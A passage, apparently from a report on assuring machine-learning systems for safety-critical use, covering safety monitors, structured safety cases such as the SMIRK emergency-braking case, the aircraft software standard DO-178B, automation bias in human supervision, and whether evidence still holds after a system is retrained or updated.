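The furnace calculation also holds only if the network and the trip fail for different reasons. Suppose both use one temperature sensor, which sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years. When it sticks, the network keeps adding fuel and the trip doesn't shut the furnace down. This shared cause alone produces 0.02 accidents a year, twenty times the original total of 0.001. A separate sensor for the trip removes this cause, although two sensors of the same make may still share a design fault.

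In vehicles, the weakness that a guard shares with the main AI is more often in perception. A guard that relies on the main AI to locate pedestrians will not prevent a collision with someone the AI has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that use no AI, which engineers can assure, from guards that depend on AI for perception, which engineers cannot yet assure to the same standard.

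A perception error can defeat a sound rule. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never established her path. A rule to brake for anything about to cross the car's lane would have failed because the software had not identified a crossing path. Developers now use better methods of combining sensors, but nobody yet knows how to assure those methods.

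One response is to give the guard its own sensors and simpler software. The software might treat cyclists and pedestrians alike and put a generous safety margin around any object. This probably helps, but the benefit is hard to measure because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and there is no feasible way to validate that the two systems fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the figures and conclude that both will fail together once in 100 million.

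A simple guard without AI can support a stronger argument because, if it has no faults, it will still work in scenes that are hard for the network. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor is 99% confident that the guard's software has no faults. Even if a faulty guard failed every time the network did, both would fail together at most once in 100,000 demands, as long as the network's error rate does not depend on whether the guard is faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect". The furnace trip could qualify, but engineers would have to account for its hardware failures separately.

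An automatic safeguard can meet a requirement that is itself wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes all modern aircraft failures to flaws in validating safety requirements and in the work that feeds into it, and none to checking software against those requirements. Its example is MCAS, the automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The designers of MCAS had not dealt with a single sensor failing, and two aircraft crashed. A safeguard that acts on a false reading can therefore cause an accident.

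### Needless interventions and nowhere to stop

A guard that uses no AI perceives the street crudely, so it may intervene late or when there is no danger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, which could cause a crash with the car behind. If engineers make the emergency system less sensitive, it will miss more real hazards. Emergency braking also covers only some types of hazard. In tests by the American Automobile Association that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, existing systems had some success against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at intersections.

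They suggest adding a second AI system between the main one and the emergency brake. This system would treat the box as an unknown obstruction, but would detect it early enough for the car to change lanes, so the emergency brake would act less often. It would serve the same purpose as the nuclear plant's limitation system, although it would be only weakly assured.

Stopping is also a poor safe state in some places. Bloomfield and Rushby report dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency responders. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may put someone at risk even if it avoids every collision.

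An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before it reaches people. Ending the flight is reasonable for a small, uncrewed aircraft over empty land. An aircraft with passengers needs a recovery function that can keep flying and eventually land, which is much harder to build and assure than one that shuts a valve.

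Zheng and colleagues still recommend a Simplex layer, in which a verified controller can take over from the model, for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. They would also require the perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that the monitor does not rely on a guess. The vehicle then needs a safe way to proceed without that information.

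Sometimes it is easier to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle could run on a separate track instead of sharing a road with cars and pedestrians. Its guard would then not need AI to detect what is around the shuttle.

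## The case for a reasoned safety case

Process records, tests, proofs and monitors each leave gaps, so none is enough on its own to establish that a vehicle is safe to put on the street. Supporters of safety cases therefore want developers to state their claims exactly, explain how all the evidence supports them, and let others challenge the explanation.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s. It became much better known after July 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but staff did not follow it properly. Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case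 for each platform, showing that they had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

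A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it.

The top claim for the braking vehicle might be that, on its approved streets, it fails to brake in time in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian in its path. The table gives a short case for this claim.

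| Smaller claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle carries the network that the engineers tested, and they kept the test data separate | Process records, such as file fingerprints and data logs | Whether the network detects pedestrians |
| The vehicle brakes in time in more than 999 of 1,000 encounters | 2,995 varied simulated encounters without a failure, some repeated on a track | Situations missing from the simulation |
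| The planning software never accelerates towards a reported object within stopping distance | Mathematical proof | Pedestrians whom the network does not report |
| A separate radar monitor brakes if the network misses someone | Tests of the monitor | People whom the radar also misses |

The argument also needs a claim that these four cover every way the vehicle could fail to brake in time. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim, and it needs its own evidence. In this example the side claim is false, because nothing in the table deals with worn brakes, and the simulation may assume new ones. The developers would have to add a claim about maintenance and support it with inspection records.

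A reviewer might also notice that the simulated encounters include no wheelchair users at night, which is an undercutting defeater. If the vehicle then fails to brake for a wheelchair user on the track at night, that failure is a rebutting defeater. The developers can retrain the network and repeat the tests, or limit the claim to daytime and keep the vehicle off the streets after dark.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

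AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build this kind of case for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides AMLAS into six stages, each with an argument template that developers fill in. The paper illustrates the method with a network that detects stop signs.

| Stage | Work | Stop-sign example |
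|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which safety requirements apply to the component | Detect a stop sign on the planned route in 95% of images taken within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measures of the model | Score at least 0.90 for average precision, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs not used in Britain, and add artificial images of heavy rain |
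| 4. Training | Record the design choices and select a model | Weigh missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Test independently on new data, and use proof where possible | Find how much fog brings the score below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the real system and monitor it | Repeat the tests after storing the weights less precisely |

The second stage is a weak point. Average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in a single score, so developers have to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the original safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so developers need other methods for the rest of the vehicle.

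UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole system. It requires an independently assessed safety case, but it sets no pass mark for performance and doesn't prescribe a technology. It gives long lists of topics and pitfalls for developers to consider. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim in the safety case once the product is in service. For the braking vehicle, one indicator might be how often it passes closer to a pedestrian than the safety case allows.

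### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the safety case. In many safety cases, the smaller claims make the larger claim they support likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a guarantee wherever possible, so they require side claims to justify the step from the smaller claims to the larger one. Developers must mark any gap in the reasoning that they can't close.

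They also ask whether the evidence could tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they recommend compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose an adequate braking network has a 99% chance of passing a test on clear daytime images, and a dangerous one has a 90% chance. The measure is 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05, so a pass is very weak evidence that the network is adequate. On a harder test, the chances might be 90% and 5%. The measure is then 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, and a pass is strong evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to invented numbers, but they still compare how likely an adequate network and a dangerous one are to pass.

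Finally, developers must search for defeaters and record how they handled each one. They can show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case, or openly accept the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until they do one of these, the affected claim and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported.

### A published case for emergency braking

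Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case required 34 items, from requirements to test results.

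When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution detector blocks emergency braking if the object looks unfamiliar. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian.

The safety case is an argument that the component meets its safety requirements within this domain. Borg and colleagues tested the component on about 209,000 simulated images that they had not used in development.

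| Measure | Limit | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component needed the anomaly detector to meet the limit on false detections. But the detector raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, out of about 152,000.

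In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two crashes, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car barely slowed. SMIRK also braked in all 25 slightly varied repeats. Even if all 50 encounters were random, independent demands, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 17 demands. SMIRK never braked for non-pedestrian objects, but these were all simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

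Because Borg and colleagues published so much detail, an outsider can look for defeaters. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while their results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The averages also hide a weakness in detecting the road worker. The test images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, but the development images include no road workers. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 of them in images of the road worker. If the three people appear about equally often at that distance, the component missed him in about 9% of images, compared with the overall limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately at each distance because they considered children the most troublesome group, but did not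 do the same for the road worker. SMIRK did brake for him in the system tests, though only in a handful of encounters.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. The simulated scenes contain only what they added, so they include few things the network might mistake for a person. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. The anomaly detector works poorly at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

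### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

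The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

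Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers should challenge the cases. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but according to the review it approved BAE's work without reading the reports. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but because these reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally, they also want developers to record defeaters throughout the work. The rule that an open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported would have stopped anyone from treating the Nimrod case as complete, but only if somebody had checked the list of defeaters.

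They also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. The developers have to answer every defeater the team raises, so the team needs only one strong one to succeed. This comes close to what Leveson asks for, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Bloomfield and Rushby described countercases in 2020 as an idea still to be evaluated. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases to guide the search, but leaves testing the classification with users to future work.

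### Combining confidence

Even an honest safety case doesn't settle how confident an assessor should be in its top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating this confidence and showed, by altering the inventors' own examples, that every method could give implausible results.

When the smaller claims are independent and together guarantee the larger one, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. If a case depends on 20 claims and an assessor is 99% confident in each, confidence in the larger claim is about 82%. At 95% each, it falls to 36%. The claims in a real case are often not independent, since one mistaken description of the streets could undermine the data, the simulation and the monitor all at once. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, but with 20 claims at 5% doubt each, this leaves no confidence.

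Another approach counts resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that would record nine resolved defeaters out of ten as 9|10. The score doesn't show whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal. An assessor can use these methods to find the weakest part of a case, but should not treat the result as a measured probability that the vehicle is safe.

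### Language models as authors and reviewers

Safety cases take a lot of work, so researchers have tried using language models to help write and check them. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's drafts with existing safety cases and found the drafts moderately accurate and close in content. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for defeaters in safety cases for two systems, and found some that engineers already knew about and some plausible new ones. Newer models may do considerably better. Neither study measured whether using language models in this way leads to safer decisions.

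Using a model to find defeaters is probably safer than using it to draft the safety case, because an engineer can easily dismiss a mistaken objection, but reviewers may miss an error in a fluent argument. Easier drafting could also produce more of the unread paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised. If the same model both writes and reviews a case, it may overlook the same hazard twice.

Software can also use formal logic to check a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a tool that does this for Assurance 2.0 cases. Such a tool can look for flaws in the reasoning, but somebody still has to establish that the evidence is true. In the SMIRK case, that would mean re-examining the images of the road worker.

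## Does following the procedures make the decisions correct?

Confidence in conventional aircraft software depends largely on evidence that the developers followed the required procedures. Supporters of this approach can point to an excellent safety record. Critics reply that nobody has measured how much the procedures contributed to that record, and that a trained network is a different kind of product.

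### The record of aircraft software

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, examined the record of DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aircraft software standard. Investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, although software had contributed to lesser accidents and incidents. Software had also made possible improved ground-proximity warnings, which had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

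Rushby found the success of DO-178B puzzling. Aircraft makers need failures to be extremely rare, but the standard requires evidence that software is correct, and more of it when a failure would be worse, from 28 objectives at level D to 66 at level A. It is not obvious why meeting 38 more objectives should lower the failure rate.

Rushby's explanation is that the extra work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so:

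P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and rely on tests to limit the chance that it fails, typically to one in 1,000. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on development assurance to make imperfection unlikely. On that assumption, if level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, the chance that it is imperfect after following the procedures must be only about one in a billion.

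Rushby doubts that the procedures achieve as much as the safety record seems to imply. The programs involved in the known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. Extensive testing of complete aircraft could plausibly limit imperfect software's chance of failure to one in 1,000. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a 10⁻⁴ chance, or one in 10,000, that the software is imperfect. This is a rough estimate that mixes failures per hour with failures per demand, but it suggests that the chance of imperfection may be 100,000 times higher than the safety record seems to imply.

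Other factors may also explain the record. Rushby mentions thorough accident investigations, the slow pace of change in aircraft design, and the small number of experienced companies that write the software. Pilots deserve some of the credit too. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) describes a Boeing 777 that pitched out of control near Perth after a unit supplying air and motion data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the flight does not count as a crash.

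Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find the argument from history unconvincing because careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software without the first causing the second. Several people at a 2014 workshop they organised thought the best teams would keep producing acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Rushby worried about manufacturers outsourcing the work to companies that follow the same standard but lack the same experience or safety culture.

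### Do stricter levels leave fewer faults?

If the procedures work, software developed to a stricter level should be safer. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, McDermid (2001) asked how far anyone could show that risk varies with level. In 2014, Daniels knew of no public figures for the defect rate at level A or for how the rate differs between levels.

The C-130J, a military transport aircraft made by Lockheed, offers a rare comparison between level A and level B software. In the 1990s, the British defence ministry required static analysis of both, which examines code for errors without running it. Andy German's published account reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure for a programming language used on the aircraft, reports the same result and adds that the analysts found significant safety-critical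 errors in code already certified to level A.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, explains in a mailing-list post, *OpenSSL Bug* (2014), that the schedule forced suppliers to hand over many programs before they had finished checking them. In a later post, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), he says that most of the analysed software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. That conflicts with the brochure, which places the analysis after certification. Two companies carried out the work, so the two accounts may describe different parts of it. Roderick Chapman (2019), who was also involved, asked in the same discussion whether Daniels meant all the code or only the programs his own team had examined.

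The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents, and only about 1% had safety implications. Comparing levels A and B was a poor test of the whole standard. By Rushby's count, level B has 65 of level A's 66 objectives, so the two differ only by one objective and by the rules on who must carry out the checks. Even with perfect data, finding no difference between the two levels would be almost no evidence about the other 65 objectives. Comparing level A with level D would have been much more informative, but nobody analysed the level D code because of the cost.

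Anomaly rates varied more between suppliers than between levels or programming languages. The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with 4 for the program written in SPARK. According to Daniels, the worst program's supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The engineer responsible for certification approval rejected the program, and another company supplied a replacement. This is only one case, but the procedures kept a bad program off the aircraft even though they had not made its developers competent.

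### Correct software with the wrong requirements

DO-178 is meant to ensure only that software meets its requirements, which engineers set in a separate process. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) report that, with 27,012 commercial jets in service, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. They also report that several had been lost or damaged when software did exactly what its requirements specified.

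In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its software was designed to deploy the ground spoilers and reverse thrust only when both main landing-gear legs carried weight, which did not happen immediately after touchdown. The level A test described in an earlier section would catch a programmer's mistake of typing "or" instead of "and" in a reverse-thrust program, but the Warsaw software would have passed because the "and" was in the requirement.

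The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious example. MCAS, the nose-down system discussed earlier, was conventional software with fixed rules, not AI. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, it responded to false sensor readings as designed, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software implemented its requirements correctly. Better coding or more thorough testing against those requirements would not have prevented either crash.

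Keeping coding errors from destroying aircraft for nearly thirty years is difficult, so the record is impressive even though it is narrow. But passengers care whether the aircraft's decisions are safe, and the record can't be used to judge that because it excludes the 737 MAX.

### Why the record does not carry over to AI

The procedures have worked best at showing that software meets its specification. Engineers can't do much of this for a braking network, because they lack the understanding of its workings that Bloomfield and Rushby consider necessary. Getting the specification right, the step that failed on the 737 MAX, is also harder for the network because part of its specification is implicit in its training images. In his slides on aircraft certification, *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, Rushby calls it unproductive to treat a learning system as just another way of implementing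 software and then try to apply DO-178B to it.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposes a process called learning assurance as an attempt to replace the assurance lost when a system uses machine learning. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the process's objectives. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, lists the project's subjects as whether data are representative, whether a model's performance can be guaranteed on new data, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. Better methods for judging these would make it harder for a developer to claim compliance with a weak dataset, but they would not show how much a better score on any of the three reduces the rate of dangerous errors in service.

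Showing that following the procedures makes the decisions correct would take failure rates from many systems, along with a record of how each one was built. Waymo's crash record for its driverless taxis covers only one company with one way of working, and there are no comparable rates for its competitors. The newer AI standards are too recent to have much of a service record. Until such figures exist, an assessor who reads that a developer completed every step of learning assurance can conclude that the developer took sensible precautions, but cannot estimate how many pedestrians the system will fail to detect.

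### Asking a person to approve

The most common operating procedure is to have a person approve or supervise the AI's output. People catch some mistakes, as the pilot near Perth did, but they catch fewer when they have come to rely on the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they monitored gauges. Half also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

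Professionals can also be misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

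Suppose the furnace's network recommends a dangerous fuel setting once in 1,000 recommendations. If the operator catches nine out of ten, as Britain's safety regulator assumes for a well-designed alarm, one dangerous setting reaches the valve per 10,000 recommendations. If the operator accepts 65% of them, as the students did, one reaches the valve per 1,500 or so, and the approval step stops only about a third of the dangerous settings. The students' figure is only an illustration, because furnace operators are not students in a simulator. The regulator's figure is for answering an alarm, which is probably easier than spotting a bad recommendation.

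Supervision is even harder when the machine acts on its own and the person only has to step in occasionally. The Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, described earlier, had a safety driver who was there to step in when needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

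The NTSB also criticised Uber. The company banned drivers from using phones and had cameras to check whether they complied, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. The design therefore depended on the driver when she was least likely to be ready. An auditor who checked only that the procedures existed would have found a trained driver, a phone ban and a camera.

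People check an AI's recommendations better when they have information that does not come from the AI and enough time to use it. A furnace operator who can see tube temperatures from separate sensors and has ten minutes before anything overheats has a reasonable chance of spotting a bad recommendation, but a safety driver with two seconds does not. Operators probably also do better if they decide on a setting before seeing the network's, since a suggestion already on the screen is hard to ignore. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

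The person also has to be good at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. This weakens the case for using human approval as the safeguard for a network that outperforms its operators. Those operators will also get less practice as the network takes over more of the work. Daniels sees growing evidence, including the loss of Air France flight 447, that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

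### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be failure data broken down by assurance level. Companies have some of this data in their defect logs but have little reason to publish figures that competitors or lawyers could use against them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary collect the data, remove the names and pass it to researchers. Companies would also have to count defects in the same way, since one may log every mistake and another only those found after the first round of tests.

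McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accidents, because accidents are rare and many other factors affect them. He would instead test whether higher levels reduce uncertainty about faults more than lower ones do, first through expert review, then through experiments and company data. Daniels proposes an experiment that researchers could run without company records. One team would verify an open-source program to level D. Another would verify the same program to level C, then do the extra work for B and A, and the researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent.

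The experiment would need to be large. Suppose a stricter level halves the number of dangerous defects that remain. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 dangerous defects in total across the two groups. If 1% of anomalies are dangerous, as on the C-130J, they would need about 7,000 anomalies. At the average anomaly rate for that aircraft's Ada programs, that would require about 280,000 lines of code.

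Smaller experiments can compare individual techniques, but only if the tasks are hard enough to reveal differences between them. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in the designs of six automotive functions. Human review, a commercial checking tool and a formal-methods tool each found all 48. The formal tool was much faster, in one case taking 10 hours instead of 52, and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool, so the trial would be worth repeating independently. The trial is good evidence about speed, but it cannot show which method leaves fewer errors in the product.

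Controlled comparisons may be easier for AI, because networks fail often enough to count. Researchers could give several teams the same pedestrian-detection task, have half of them follow learning assurance, and test all the resulting networks on images that no team had seen. If one group's networks missed 4% of pedestrians and the other's missed 2%, about 1,100 independent encounters per group would be enough to detect the difference between the networks. The researchers would also need many teams, because on the C-130J the choice of supplier made the most difference.

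## Does the evidence still hold after something changes?

Developers usually change an AI system after it has been assessed. They retrain the braking network on new images, update the software around it or move the vehicles to another city. Operating conditions also change, as when a refinery buys a different crude oil or its temperature sensors wear. After each change, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes existing practice as often "all-or-nothing", with assessors either reusing the old operating record in full or discarding it.

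Engineers can usually show that a fix to conventional software has not introduced faults elsewhere, but Adelard warns that this is not possible for a trained network. Adding images of wheelchair users may change how the network responds to cyclists, and even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different model. Adelard therefore expects that any change to the data or training process will probably require complete revalidation.

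### What each kind of evidence loses

Process records hold up best because they are meant to show what changed. An assessor can tell from the version log that the developers added 50,000 images and did not change the camera software. The log does not show whether the new network detects pedestrians as well as the old one. It may also omit changes that nobody thought of as changes to the AI, such as a replacement windscreen that tints the camera image.

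Test statistics describe one version under one mix of conditions. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If a tenth of its encounters happen at night, it misses 1.9 in 10,000 overall. In a city where three tenths happen at night, it misses 3.7 in 10,000, although the network is the same and the new city contains nothing unfamiliar. An assessor needs separate figures for day and night to recalculate the overall rate for the new city.

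After retraining the furnace network, engineers have to repeat any proof about it, which can be quick if the network is as small as those for ACAS Xu. They also have to recheck the set of inputs it covers, because a proof for one range of fuel gases does not cover a richer gas. If a worn sensor reads 10 degrees low, the proof still holds for the sensor's readings but may no longer hold for the actual tube temperatures.

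A monitor can still work after the network it checks is retrained, as long as the monitor's own assumptions still hold. For example, a trip that closes the fuel valve at a set temperature will do so regardless of what the network has learned. But the share of accidents the trip prevents can change, because that depends on which mistakes the network makes.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and paired each version with the same emergency-braking monitor, which used a separate laser sensor and no machine learning. They ran each version on 2,400 trips, then replayed the trips with the monitor to see which crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions on streets with twice the usual number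 of vehicles.

| Measure | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version of the network crashed 26% less on its own, but with the monitor the car crashed 18% more. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. Both versions were far too dangerous for a real street, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the network and the monitor together after every change, which is much more work than assessing them separately.

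In a safety case, developers can trace a change to the claims that depended on the old system. If they retrain the vehicle's vision network, they have to reopen the claims about the simulated encounters and the radar monitor. The proof about the planning software still holds, and so do the inspection records for the brakes.

### One hundred million miles and twenty releases

Whether to keep or discard evidence matters most for road mileage, which takes years to collect. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that any equipment change, software update or expansion of the operating area can make past data less predictive of future safety.

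Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a serious crash. If one unchanged system drove them all in unchanged conditions, the zero-failure rule puts its serious-crash rate below 0.03 per million miles with 95% confidence. Now suppose the company issued 20 releases over that distance, each driven 5 million miles. If the assessor treats the releases as unrelated, only the last 5 million miles count towards the current one, and the limit rises to 0.6 per million.

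This can decide whether the company may claim to be safer than human drivers. In Waymo's comparison, the human benchmark was 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A limit of 0.03 is far below that benchmark, but a limit of 0.6 is nearly three times the benchmark. A release exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have a 35% chance of completing 5 million miles without such a crash.

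If the releases differed, the lower figure limits only their average. Nineteen of them could have been almost perfect while the current one was as bad as 0.6 per million. The next release will start with no miles driven.

### Carrying confidence forward

The 95 million miles from earlier releases may still count as evidence if each release closely resembles the one before. The developers have to argue for that resemblance, and the weaker their argument, the less the old miles can contribute.

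Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate that limit using conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. The assessor states a probability *φ* that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. The assessor also has some confidence that each version meets an engineering goal, a failure probability of at most *ε*, which is stricter than the required limit *p*. If the old version has a very long failure-free record and the new one has handled *n* demands without failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the new version meets the requirement:

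*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

When *n* is zero, the result is *φ*. An assessor who is 95% sure that an update did no harm can be 95% confident in the new version before it has faced a single demand, but no amount of further experience with the old version can raise that figure.

Suppose the requirement is one failure in 1,000 encounters and the goal is one in 10,000. After 1,000 failure-free encounters with the new version, the assessor's confidence rises from 95% to about 98%. Without the old record, an assessor who began 80% confident that the new version met the goal would need about 1,730 failure-free encounters to reach 95%.

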